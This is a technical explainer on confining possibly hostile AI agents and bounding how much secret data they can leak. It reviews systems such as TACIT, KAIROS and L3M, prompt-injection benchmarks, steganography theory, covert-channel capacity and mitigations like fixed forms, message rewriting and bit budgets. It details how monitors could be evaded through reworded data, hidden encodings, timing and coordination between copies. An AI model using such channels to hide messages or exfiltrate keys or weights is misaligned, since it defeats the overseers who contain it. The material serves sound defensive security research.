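The local model reads the secrets in full, which is why it is listed as trusted. The type system ensures that the planner's program gives this model no capabilities, but it can't prevent the service running the model from retaining what the model reads. If the service retained the text of a contract and later used it to answer an ordinary question from the planner, the text would leave its container. The operator therefore has to ensure that the service retains nothing between calls.

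The local model needs less trust than this might suggest, because it has no tools and its answers stay in containers. If it were hostile, it could still mislead the user with a false summary or signal to the planner by varying its response time.

### TACIT's experiments

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a sample software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 as planners. Each planner attempted 12 legitimate tasks combined with 10 different injection attacks, for a total of 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to have the authority to see them. The researchers ran every trial once with the secrets in containers and once with the secrets as ordinary text. The table shows the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

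| Planner | Type of trial | Secrets in containers | Secrets as ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Injection | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Malicious user | 100% | 81.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Injection | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Malicious user | 100% | 27.3% |

The containers didn't make the agents less useful. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the legitimate tasks with them and 83.3% without, while MiniMax completed 90.0% and 88.3%. Without containers, Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack, so its lower score may be an artefact.

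The trials with a malicious user come closer to testing a hostile model than most benchmarks, because MiniMax often tried to hand over the secrets and the compiler stopped it. But neither planner was trying to leak secrets on its own initiative, and the researchers checked only whether secret content appeared in the output, so they would have missed a leak through running time. A working type checker should also be expected to get a perfect score. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the implementation does what its designers intended, but little evidence about channels they left out.

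On AgentDojo, TACIT blocked all but one of 1,926 attacks across two models. In the exception, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's hotel, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack. TACIT completed between 40% and 69% of tasks, depending on the model and environment. With o4-mini-high, it completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in all four environments. The gap was largest for office tasks, where TACIT completed 53% and CaMeL completed 81%.

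These AgentDojo results concern injection rather than secrecy. In the travel environment, the containers hid hotel reviews, which an attacker might have written, but the planner could read the user's passport and credit card numbers as ordinary text.

Odersky and colleagues also tested whether writing Scala makes agents perform worse. On simulated customer service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala than with ordinary tool calls. On a benchmark of software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with Scala, compared with 43.3% without it. The planners could read all the relevant data in these tests, so the results show that agents can use the language, but not how well they work when they can't see the data.

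### KAIROS's three confinement guarantees

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole agent inside a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that runs on a real one. A monitor outside the virtual machine checks every change to the user's files and every network request. The monitor needs no information about what happened inside, so it works with unmodified closed-source agents. It also covers scripts that the model writes, which a monitor that checks only declared tool calls can miss.

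KAIROS makes three guarantees, whatever the agent does:

1. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor.
2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
3. If the monitor refuses an effect, nobody outside can observe it.

These guarantees assume that the virtual machine has no other exits and that the monitor and the computer it runs on work correctly. They also assume that the model provider doesn't collude with the attacker, since KAIROS logs the agent's traffic to the provider but lets all of it through. An operator can drop this assumption by running the model inside the virtual machine. Hempel and colleagues exclude covert channels, escapes from the virtual machine, and harm from the text of the agent's answer to the user.

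Other recent sandboxes make similar assumptions about the agent. *SideKernel* (2026) treats a coding agent as the adversary regardless of why it turned hostile. *Airlock* (2026) goes further than KAIROS by assuming that the agent has already escaped its sandbox and controls the operating system around it. A separate protected virtual machine checks the agent's file and network operations. However, *Airlock*'s guarantees don't cover the misuse of remote services that the agent has permission to use, such as a leak through the finance agent's e-mail account.

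Confinement gives operators a point where they can stop a leak, but it doesn't determine which messages to stop. A monitor that released every message would satisfy all three of KAIROS's guarantees.

### Authorisation in KAIROS

A separate authorisation layer decides what to release. The monitor records the values that the agent has received from trusted sources, and the pieces of text that it has read from sensitive ones. When the agent proposes an effect e, the monitor refuses it if an explicit rule forbids it. Otherwise, it checks that the values that steer the effect, such as the recipient of a message, match values from trusted sources. It also looks for sensitive text in the message. If ℓ(e) is the join of the labels of the sensitive text it finds, and c is the clearance of the destination, it requires

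ℓ(e) ⊑ c

The monitor releases the effect if both checks succeed. If either fails, it defers the decision to an "oracle", which can be a language model or a human.

The monitor finds sensitive text by comparing strings, ignoring only differences in capitalisation and spacing. Mistakes about recipients are much safer than mistakes about content, because the monitor asks the oracle when it doesn't recognise a recipient but treats a message as harmless when it doesn't recognise sensitive text. If the finance agent reworded the sales figures in an e-mail to a supplier whom the user named in the task, the monitor would release the message without consulting the oracle.

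For their authorisation layer, Hempel and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent may follow an attacker's instructions completely but doesn't deliberately transform data to hide where it came from. Against an agent that does transform data this way, they claim only the three confinement guarantees.

A conservative join of the labels of everything the agent has read would remove the need for this assumption. Hempel and colleagues agree that this is sound, but they expect it to defer nearly every effect once the agent has read something untrusted. An operator worried only about leaks could apply the join to confidentiality labels alone. An agent that had read no secrets could then work normally, while one that had read the sales figures could write only to people cleared to see them.

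### Deferred decisions

KAIROS lets the agent continue while a decision is pending. For example, an attacker's guide to setting up a code repository might include an instruction to install a *hook*, a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Hooks are often legitimate, so the policy defers the change, and the monitor applies it to a copy of the files that only the agent can see. When the agent saves its work, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outsider. The policy blocks that request, and the oracle discards the hook based on this evidence of what it does.

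The monitor can also hold a network request and give the agent a stand-in reply. It can't do this when the agent needs the real answer to continue, so the oracle then has to decide immediately.

Deferral works well against an attack that becomes apparent soon after the suspicious step, but it helps much less against a model that knows the procedure and can behave well until the oracle has released the change.

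### KAIROS's results

On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent, KAIROS reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. Without an attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with KAIROS and 82.7% with no defence. CaMeL reduced the share of successful attacks further, to 0.2%, but the agent completed only 38.0% of its tasks.

Hempel and colleagues also tested a strict mode that refuses everything the policy would otherwise defer. It stopped about as many attacks as the normal mode but completed only 42.7% of tasks. The policy therefore provided nearly all the security in this test, and the oracle mainly served to allow legitimate work.

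KAIROS did somewhat worse in harder tests. When an attacker used a language model to rewrite its injections over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The attacks that got past KAIROS exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document's instructions. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, KAIROS let 1.7% of attacks succeed, but the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% for an undefended agent.

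All these figures measure prompt injection, not how often KAIROS would stop a hostile model. The benchmarks simulate their tools in software, so the tests didn't use the virtual machine and instead converted each simulated tool call into the kind of event the monitor would receive. Even the 42.7% for strict mode doesn't show what would be lost by containing a hostile model, because strict mode still releases sensitive text that it doesn't recognise. In ordinary runs of the normal mode, the policy released 83% of effects without consulting the oracle, and a model that disguised its data would try to use this route.

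Confinement itself adds negligible delay compared with the time a model takes to respond. In separate measurements, the virtual machine's file and network checks added about two milliseconds or less per operation.

### What the model has read and what it sends

A model that has never seen a secret can't encode it, however capable or determined it is. Once the model has read the secret, any message it writes might contain part of the secret in a form that nobody else recognises, so an operator has to control all of its output.

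Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, a framework for agents from Amazon, express this as a bound. For a type of secret K, let in(K) be the amount of K-labelled data that has entered the agent's context, and let out(K) be the amount of data the agent has sent after reading some of it. Then

leak(K) ≤ min(in(K), out(K))

An agent that has read 64 bytes of secrets and then sent two 50-byte requests can have leaked at most 64 bytes. If it had read a whole contract, the limit would be the 100 bytes it sent. The bound covers only the channels the operator counts, so it misses leaks through timing. It also leaves out secrets the model learned in training.

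TACIT keeps in(K) at zero for the planner, so nobody has to judge whether the planner's messages are innocent. KAIROS allows in(K) to be large and gives the operator a place to limit out(K). Enforcing such a limit requires accounting that is still only a design. Eisenach and colleagues haven't yet built it into L3M.

Keeping secrets from the planner is therefore the stronger arrangement where the task permits it, which is mainly when the planner can choose its next step without knowing their contents.

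| Task | What the planner must learn from the secret |
|---|---|
| Compare contracts and summarise the changes for their owner | Nothing |
| Remove names from employee reviews and save the result as confidential | Nothing |
| Start planning a meeting if a confidential e-mail asks for one | One yes-or-no answer |
| Negotiate with a supplier within a secret price limit | The limit |
| Fix a bug in confidential source code | Much of the code |

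TACIT suits tasks where someone can specify the steps in advance and the result goes to a person who is allowed to read the secret. In its tests, agents summarised a confidential incident report and anonymised employee reviews in this way. The yes-or-no answer would require a deliberate exception that releases one bit.

Research at an AI company mostly resembles the last row. A coding agent can't improve a training program it isn't allowed to read, so containing it depends on controlling its outputs. The finance agent falls in between. It could produce the sales summary without seeing the figures, and a separate run that never had access to them could answer the suppliers.

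### Dividing a task between agents

Eisenach and colleagues describe a way to divide research that needs both private data and the internet. A private agent can read a project's source code but has no network access. A second agent, the researcher, can search for papers but can't read the project's files. The two communicate only by mail. For example, the private agent might ask about recent advances in a training method, and the researcher would reply with a summary.

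Suppose the private agent sends one letter of exactly k bytes. Let S be the private source code, E everything that the researcher sends out, and Z the information that was already public. The *mutual information* I(S; E | Z) is the number of bits that E reveals about S to someone who already knows Z. If the letter is the only connection through which the researcher can learn about S, then

I(S; E | Z) ≤ 8k bits

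A 64-byte letter can carry at most 512 bits, however many searches the researcher makes and even if both models are hostile and working together. That is far too little for a code repository but enough for two 256-bit keys. With n letters of k bytes each, the limit is 8kn bits.

The conditions are demanding because all letters must have the same length, and the operator must account for their number, their timing and any files that both agents can reach. L3M can give the agents separate permissions, but it doesn't yet limit what passes between them. Its designers also warn that "bounded authority is not secrecy", since an agent that is allowed to read a key and publish a file can publish the key.

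Tighter permissions lowered L3M's success rate on 37 command-line tasks. With Claude Opus 5 and three attempts at each task, the rate was 41.7% when the agent could run arbitrary shell commands and 27.0% when every tool had to be either reversible or limited in advance. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, reached 59.5% with its permission checks off, so L3M's scores are low partly because its developers haven't tuned it. The tests didn't include the division between a private agent and a researcher.

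*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) applies a similar division to individual commands on a Linux computer. A developer can connect several programs in a pipeline and give each one different permissions. For example, one program might read a private file but have no network access, and pass its output to another program that can't open the file. Starting a sandbox adds about 5 milliseconds.

Wang and Zheng point out that Sandlock restricts what each program in a pipeline can access but not what it passes to the next. If a later program has network access, a hostile earlier program could pass it an entire private file. L3M's container pipelines are stricter, and no step can use the network after an earlier step has read private data.

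## How much can leak through permitted outputs

Many tasks require a model to read a secret and then act where uncleared people can see it. Such a model can always reveal something. Suppose the finance agent has read the sales figures and now has to answer a supplier, and eight different replies would all be acceptable. If its choice depends on the figures, someone who knows what each choice means learns up to three bits, because 2³ = 8. As with a quarantined model's choice from a fixed list, a free choice among k acceptable actions carries up to

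log₂ k bits

A reviewer who reads the reply won't find anything wrong with it, since all eight replies are fine.

*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) derives the same quantity for two colluding agents. If the policy leaves M valid alternatives and the receiver can tell them apart, each message can carry about log₂ M bits. A stricter format removes some choices, such as the order of the fields in a form, but not the choice between two plans that would both work. The capacity is zero only when the policy leaves the model no choice (M = 1).

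Models leak information through their choices even when they aren't trying to. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave seven models a secret word and asked them to write something unrelated, such as a short story, and all seven leaked information about the word. Instructions to suppress the leak generally reduced it but didn't eliminate it, and they had no measurable effect on Claude Opus. Stories and long jokes leaked information, but short jokes gave a guesser almost no help. The formula predicts this difference, because a story involves far more choices than a one-line joke.

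### Capacity and the chance of a correct guess

*Quantitative information flow* is the branch of security theory that measures leaks instead of forbidding them all. Let X be the secret and Y everything the observer sees. The *capacity* of a channel is the largest mutual information between the two, over all the ways the secret might be distributed:

C = max I(X; Y)

If the observer sees exactly which of k actions the agent took, the channel's capacity C is log₂ k bits per use. Noise lowers the capacity but rarely eliminates it. If a one-bit signal arrives wrong 10% of the time, the channel still carries about 0.53 bits per use.

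Mutual information is an average number of bits, however, and averages can be misleading. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, proposed measuring how likely an observer is to guess the whole secret in one try. Before seeing anything, the observer's best chance is the probability of the likeliest secret, which Smith calls the *vulnerability*:

V(X) = maxₓ P(X = x)

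After seeing the output, the observer's chance is on average

V(X | Y) = Σ_y P(Y = y) · maxₓ P(X = x | Y = y)

The *min-entropy leakage* is the growth in this chance, expressed in bits:

log₂ [V(X | Y) / V(X)]

One of Smith's examples shows why the choice of measure matters. For a random 256-bit key, it compares two programs. The first publishes the whole key if its last three bits are zero, and otherwise publishes the number 1. The second always publishes the last 33 bits.

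| Program | Mutual information | Min-entropy leakage | Chance of guessing the key afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole key, one time in eight | 32.2 bits | About 253 bits | 1 in 8 |
| Last 33 bits, every time | 33 bits | 33 bits | 1 in 2²²³ |

The second program scores slightly worse on mutual information, although it leaves the key safe in practice. A hostile model that usually behaves well and occasionally leaks everything resembles the first program, so an operator protecting a key should use min-entropy leakage. Mutual information is more useful for a memo, where half the text may be worth nearly as much as the whole. *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes a long-standing debate between supporters of the two measures.

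Smith also proved that if a program is deterministic and every secret is equally likely, the min-entropy leakage is exactly log₂ of the number of possible outputs. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, but an upper limit of the same size still applies. For each possible output, the probability that it occurs and that the observer's best guess is right can't exceed V(X). Adding this up over k outputs gives

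V(X | Y) ≤ k · V(X)

so the leakage is at most log₂ k. The operator only has to count the possible outputs, and doesn't need to know how the model chooses among them or what it intends.

### Adding up the steps

An agent that takes n steps, with kᵢ options at step i, can produce k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ different sequences. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

log₂(k₁ × … × kₙ) = log₂ k₁ + … + log₂ kₙ

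Tailor proves a similar limit for agents that adapt each message to the earlier ones. If turn t leaks at most bₜ bits to someone who already knows everything before it, the whole conversation leaks at most b₁ + … + bₙ bits. Typed labels such as those in FIDES limit only one term of this sum.

Adding up the most that each output can leak gives an upper limit on the total, and the real leak can be much smaller. Smith compares a password check with a test of whether a secret number is larger than a guess. Each has two possible results, so each leaks at most one bit per guess. But 20 wrong guesses at a password only rule out 20 passwords, while 20 well-chosen comparisons can pick out one number from over a million.

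A password check leaks slowly because the person guessing doesn't know the password. A hostile model knows the secret and can leak as much as each step allows, so an operator should plan for a total leak equal to the sum of those limits.

### Kinds of channel

It is more practical to sort an agent's leaks by what an observer can see than by the part of the computer that carries them, which was Lampson's main criterion.

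| Kind | What varies | Upper limit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The text of a message of b bytes | 8b bits | 1,000 bytes: 8,000 bits |
| Choice of action | Which of k actions the agent takes | log₂ k bits | 8 actions: 3 bits |
| Order | The order of n different actions | log₂(n!) bits | 10 e-mails: 21.8 bits |
| Timing | Which of m distinguishable delays comes before an action | log₂ m bits | 4 delays: 2 bits |
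| Volume | How many messages the agent sends, from 0 to N | log₂(N + 1) bits | 0 to 15 messages: 4 bits |
| Success or failure | Whether an attempt works | 1 bit per attempt | 1 attempt: 1 bit |

An agent can use several of these channels at once, and their capacities add up. This is why Eisenach and colleagues attach such strict conditions to their limit for letters between agents.

Content has by far the largest capacity, but a message that has to pass as an ordinary reply can't use all of it. The usable capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of acceptable replies. Nobody can count these exactly, but the number grows quickly with length. A reply of ten sentences, each with two acceptable wordings, has 1,024 possible versions, so it can carry 10 bits.

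Labels cover some of these channels better than others. FIDES's permitted-flow rule covers only content, while *SPA*'s stricter check also covers the choice and order of actions. Neither fully covers timing, volume or failure.

### When a warden can't detect the message

If some leakage is unavoidable, an operator might hope to notice when a model uses it to send a message. *Steganography* is the practice of hiding that a message exists, whereas encryption hides only the message's content. The theory of steganography started with a puzzle that Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape but can communicate only through a warden, who reads every letter and will separate them if anything looks suspicious.

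Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* describes messages that carry extra bits to prove who sent them. The sender can use some of these bits for a hidden message, which weakens the proof of identity but leaves the visible text unchanged. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden message can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher. The warden who reads the messages accepts the extra bits as a normal part of them, just as an operator accepts an agent's freedom to choose its words.

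#### Cachin's definition

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test. Let P_C be the probability distribution of ordinary messages and P_S that of messages with something hidden in them. The relative entropy measures how different they are:

D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σₓ P_C(x) · log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

A hiding scheme is ε-secure if this is at most ε. At ε = 0 the two distributions are identical, and the warden can do no better than guess. If the warden must never accuse an innocent sender, the probability β of missing a hidden message satisfies

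β ≥ 2^(−ε)

With ε = 0.01, the warden misses a single hidden message at least 99.3% of the time, but detection gets much easier with repetition. If the messages are independent, the relative entropy is 0.01 bits per message, and the warden tolerates a small rate of false alarms, the best test has roughly a 2⁻¹⁰ chance, or one in a thousand, of missing the hidden traffic after 1,000 messages. An agent that sends thousands of messages a day therefore has to imitate ordinary text very closely to stay hidden.

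This calculation assumes that the warden knows what ordinary messages look like. Cachin warns that the theory is only as good as its model of real data. A string of random bits is perfectly secure if ordinary messages are random bits too, but no real warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

With language models, the problem is finding a trustworthy sample of ordinary text. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this is circular for a model's written reasoning, because collecting harmless examples requires already knowing which ones are harmless. Another model's text is a poor substitute, since ordinary reasoning varies a lot between models.

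Anwar and colleagues instead compare how much a message improves the decisions of a receiver who may know the code with how much it improves those of an equally capable reader who doesn't. A larger improvement for the receiver suggests hidden content, even if the text looks normal. This could work between two agents in the same company, where the operator can watch both. It is much less useful when the receiver is an outsider whose decisions the company can't observe.

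#### The result of Hopper, Langford and von Ahn

Cachin's standard allows the warden unlimited computing power. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), asked instead what a warden with realistic computing power could detect. Their warden knows the hiding method and the distribution of ordinary messages, and may even choose the text that the sender hides. Only the key that the sender and receiver share is unknown. The scheme is secure if, for every practical test W, the difference

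|P(W raises the alarm | hidden message) − P(W raises the alarm | ordinary message)|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks extremely fast as the key gets longer.

Hopper and colleagues proved that secure schemes exist under three conditions. First, there must be *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and which most of modern cryptography assumes. Second, the sender must be able to sample ordinary messages. Third, those messages must be somewhat unpredictable, so that the sender has something to choose. In the 2009 journal version, they note that a "message" can also be an action or a pause, so the theorem isn't limited to text.

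The 2002 paper stresses that sampling is the weakest point. The proof assumes a perfect source that can produce many independent versions of the next message. A human letter writer can't do that, but a language model comes much closer because it generates plausible next messages. Researchers have shown that language models can hide bits in ordinary-looking text, for example in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025).

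The theorem means an operator can't count on a better detector to solve the problem, though it doesn't establish that a particular model could meet its conditions unaided during a task. A limit on capacity is safer than a detector because it applies whether or not anyone notices the message.

### What the receiver needs

In the classical theory, the sender and receiver share a secret key and a method for reading the hidden text. A hostile model may have no such receiver outside the company, which is probably the best reason to think that subtle channels matter less than their capacity suggests.

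Two copies of one model may not need to communicate to settle on a convention. They have the same weights and training, so the convention one copy would choose may also be the one the other would expect. The operator also has the weights, but can't simply find the convention by inspecting them. It is uncertain how reliably copies could coordinate this way.

Parties who have never met or exchanged a secret can also send each other hidden messages, using a method from *Public-Key Steganography* (von Ahn and Hopper, 2004). The method is secure only against wardens with limited computing power, but that includes every real warden.

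Sometimes a receiver needs only access to the same model to decode a leak. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, 2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number, told them to protect it, and then made ordinary, unrelated requests. All eight refused every direct request for the number. The researchers then trained a separate decoder for each model, using only text that any paying customer could obtain, and tried to recover the number from the harmless answers.

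When the secrets were two-digit numbers, the best decoders recovered every one from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, they recovered 82% of the secrets from Opus exactly. With eight digits, they got 41% of Gemini's digits right, compared with 10% for random guesses. Two of the eight models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, leaked nothing measurable at four digits or more.

More capable models tended to leak more, and a more detailed instruction to keep the secret increased the leakage. On Opus, the share of digits recovered rose from 5% with a one-line instruction to 64% with a long policy. A monitor that reads for meaning would miss most of this leakage, because the information lay in features such as length, formatting and word patterns.

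These are best-case figures for the attacker, who picked the most revealing requests and had to know the length of the number. But the models weren't trying to leak anything, so a model that cooperated with its reader could presumably leak more. An AI company's unreleased model has some protection here, since outsiders can't query it to train a decoder.

### A key, a memo and a set of weights

Whether a given capacity is dangerous depends on the size of the secret. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 messages a day, or one every 8.6 seconds, and each carries one hidden bit. A 256-bit key then takes

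256 / 10,000 days ≈ 37 minutes

A 2,000-byte memo has 16,000 bits and takes 1.6 days to leak. One terabyte of model weights has 8 × 10¹² bits and takes about 2.2 million years. The next table varies the number of bits per message.

| Hidden bits per message | 256-bit key | 2,000-byte memo | 1 terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 days | 160 days | 219 million years |
| 1 | 37 minutes | 1.6 days | 2.2 million years |
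| 100 | Under 30 seconds | 23 minutes | 22,000 years |
| 10,000 | One message | Two messages | 219 years |

The key leaks quickly at every rate in the table. To delay that for a year, the operator would have to keep the leak below one bit per 14,000 messages, which is hard to imagine for an agent that writes free text.

A channel that has to look like ordinary correspondence is too slow to leak the weights. Even at 100 bits per message and with hundredfold compression, the transfer would take over 200 years. At 10,000 bits per message (the bottom row), each message would carry 1,250 bytes of secret data and nothing else, so it would look more like an encrypted file than a letter. With the same compression, one agent could send the weights this way in about 2.2 years, and a hundred agents sending different parts could do it in eight days. Protecting the weights therefore depends mostly on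 blocking bulk transfers.

At 100 bits per message the memo leaks within half an hour, but at 0.01 bits the news may be out of date before it arrives. Less has to leak than the file size suggests, because English text compresses well and the memo may matter only for a single fact, such as whether a merger will go ahead, which takes one bit.

A well-equipped attacker who can test guesses offline can recover a 256-bit key after 200 of its bits have leaked, because that leaves only 2⁵⁶ possibilities to search.

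### Official limits on bandwidth

The US Department of Defense faced the same problem in the 1980s, when it wrote the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (TCSEC) for computers that handle classified data. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, acknowledges that some channels are too deeply built in to remove and that slowing them also slows the system for legitimate users. It therefore sets thresholds in bits per second. The last three columns of the table apply these thresholds to the secrets in the example.

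| Rate | Guidance | 256-bit key | 2,000-byte memo | 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | Anything faster is "high" | 2.6 seconds | 2.7 minutes | 2,500 years |
| 1 bit per second | Anything slower is acceptable in most settings | 4.3 minutes | 4.4 hours | 250,000 years |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | Administrators should be able to audit anything faster, where possible | 43 minutes | 1.9 days | 2.5 million years |

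The upper threshold was based on the speed of terminals at the time, many of which ran at about 100 bits per second. It seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak data as fast as it normally displayed it.

An agent that sends 10,000 messages a day and leaks one bit in each leaks an average of 0.12 bits per second. That rate is well within the acceptable range and barely above the threshold for auditing, but it is enough to leak a 256-bit key in 37 minutes. These limits make sense for large archives and model weights, but they don't protect secrets as small as a key.

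The recommendation to audit slow channels also depends on an auditor being able to detect their use. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* expands on the TCSEC's advice, and Hopper and colleagues cite its reliance on auditing as a reason for studying whether such detection is possible. Their theorem implies that a well-hidden message can be undetectable even if the auditor has a complete record of everything the agent sent.

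For a small secret, the operator needs a limit on the total number of bits over the secret's lifetime. If b bits have leaked about a random 256-bit key, the chance of guessing it in one try is at most

2^(b − 256)

An operator who wants to keep this chance below 2⁻¹²⁸ must allow fewer than 128 bits in total. At one bit per message, the agent would reach this limit in about 18 minutes. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents with a running account of capacity, which also covers encodings nobody has thought of. Once the agent reaches the limit, the operator has to replace the key or stop the agent from doing anything that uncleared people can see.

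## Ways to slow the leak

An operator can slow a leak by restricting what the agent writes, rewriting its messages, controlling when they are sent, and capping the total amount it sends. Each measure reduces the agent's usefulness or speed.

### Fixed forms

The simplest way to cut capacity is to replace free text with a form. The model picks values for a few fields, and a fixed program checks them and writes the message. Suppose the finance agent answers suppliers who want to know when they will be paid. Its form has a status with four options and a payment date within the next 30 days, and the program copies the invoice number from the supplier's own e-mail. The model can give 4 × 30 = 120 different replies, so each reply carries at most

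log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits

FIDES's typed labels apply the same principle to answers inside an agent.

The agent can't help a supplier whose question doesn't fit the form, and someone has to design a form for every kind of message. Adding a comment box would undo most of the benefit, because 200 characters of free text can carry up to 1,600 bits. Even without one, each reply can leak 6.9 bits, so 38 replies are enough to leak a 256-bit key. If the accounting system filled in the payment date, the model would choose only the status, and leaking the key would take 128 replies.

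Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, take this idea to an extreme to protect the weights of a very capable model. They propose that it give only yes-or-no answers to questions from a weaker model, which writes the reply to the user. In their tests, Claude Haiku attempted a problem, asked Claude Opus ten questions about its own solution, and revised it using the answers. The ten answers, one bit each, let Haiku solve 23% to 72% of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku alone couldn't on easier benchmarks, and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

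These figures overstate how well the method works. Haiku did almost as well on most benchmarks when it answered its own questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it recovered 19% of the problems this way and 23% with Opus's help. Opus also had the correct solutions, which it wouldn't have in real use. The arrangement protects weights much better than keys, because a hostile Opus would choose all ten bits itself and could pass a 256-bit key to the weaker model in 26 problems.

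### Rewriting messages in a standard form

If the agent has to write free text, a monitor can rewrite each message before sending it. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* describes such a monitor and comes from Enclawed, the company that makes it. The monitor first removes differences that a human reader wouldn't see and puts the fields of structured data in a fixed order, neither of which loses anything a reader would miss. Later steps replace variations in wording and grammar with one standard choice, or have another language model rephrase the whole message. The result should mean the same as the original, but the agent no longer controls the exact wording.

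By default, the monitor applies only the lossless steps and a filter for known credentials, and it logs what the other steps would have done. In this mode, it removed an average of 60.2% of the capacity of the hidden text channels in Enclawed's tests. With every step active, it removed 100%, but that result covers only the hiding methods implemented in Enclawed, and the tests didn't measure the rephrasing model.

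Rewriting can't remove information carried by a message's meaning. If the agent can choose among eight acceptable replies that mean different things, its choice can convey three bits even after perfect rewriting. For pictures, the monitor reduces fine detail unless an approved program has signed the file. One property of images still carries up to 3 bits per picture, because removing it entirely would make the pictures unusable.

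The lossy steps can damage computer code or a carefully formatted table. Rephrasing adds a delay and a fee for every message, and it makes a second language model part of the trusted computing base. That model has to read the hostile model's text, which might contain instructions for it. Enclawed's monitor tells the rephrasing model to treat the text purely as data, but according to the paper this only reduces the risk. If the rephrasing model is unavailable, the monitor sends the text without rephrasing it, which is a poor choice because a hostile agent might find a way to cause the failure. A copy of the agent's own model would also be a poor choice for rephrasing, since the two copies might share a convention for hidden messages.

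### Fixed release times

To stop an agent from signalling through its timing, the monitor can queue messages and release them at a constant rate. Enclawed found that this reduced the test channel's measured capacity to zero, while rounding the sending times left about a fifth of it. Random delays are less disruptive than a constant rate, but they only make the signal noisier.

This result assumes that the agent sends fast enough to keep messages waiting. If the queue is empty, nothing leaves at the next release time, and the recipient can notice the gap. With one release an hour, gaps can carry up to 24 bits a day, so a 256-bit key would take 11 days. The operator can fill the gaps with dummy messages, which the monitor supports but leaves off by default. Dummy messages work well on an encrypted link between two offices, where an eavesdropper can't tell them from real ones, but a supplier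 would notice an empty e-mail. Hourly releases also delay each message by half an hour on average, even if no others are waiting.

Predictive mitigation, which Aslan Askarov, Danfeng Zhang and Andrew Myers introduced in 2010, avoids a permanently slow schedule. The system predicts when messages will be ready and releases them only at those times. As long as the predictions are right, the release times reveal nothing. If no message is ready at a predicted time, the system switches to a slower schedule, for instance by doubling the interval between releases.

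Suppose the interval starts at one second. Missing k releases then takes at least

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1 seconds

so at most 16 misses fit into a day. Each can happen at one of at most 86,400 moments, or not at all, which limits the day's timing leak to

16 × log₂ 86,401 ≈ 262 bits

The limit then grows very slowly, reaching about 375 bits after ten days. A model that used all 16 misses would also slow itself to one message every 18 hours, which somebody would presumably notice. However, 262 bits is enough to leak a 256-bit key, so an operator protecting keys would need to start with a longer interval or allow fewer misses.

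Wei-Ming Hu's *fuzzy time* (1991), developed for Digital's cancelled secure operating system, made every clock that programs could read slightly inaccurate. Programs that can't measure time precisely have trouble exchanging fast timing signals, but software that needs an accurate clock also works less well. Fuzzy time is less useful when the receiver is outside the system and has their own clock.

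The NRL Pump, which Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory presented in 1993, protects a connection that carries data from a less secret system to a more secret one. The sender needs confirmation that each message arrived, but if the secret system sent these confirmations itself, it could leak information to the sender by delaying them. The Pump stores the messages and sends the confirmations, adding random delays based on how quickly the secret system has been accepting messages on average. The secret system can still influence that average, which leaves a slow, noisy channel. A similar device could feed outside documents to an agent that works with secrets, but it would not stop the agent from leaking secrets in the content of its replies.

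### A budget for each destination

Enclawed's monitor gives each destination an allowance of bits that refills at a set rate. It estimates how much hidden data each message could carry and deducts that amount. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

Because the allowance refills, it limits the speed of a leak but not the total. If the account starts with B bits and refills at r bits per hour, the leak after t hours is at most

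B + rt

With B = 64 and r = 1, an agent could leak 128 bits in 64 hours, so an operator with a 128-bit limit for a key would have to replace the key before then.

This calculation is only as accurate as the monitor's estimates. The monitor checks for signs of encoded data, such as long random-looking strings, and is designed to overestimate how much they carry, so its estimate for a harmless attachment may be too high. An ordinary sentence whose wording hides a message shows no such signs, so the monitor's estimate for it would probably be too low.

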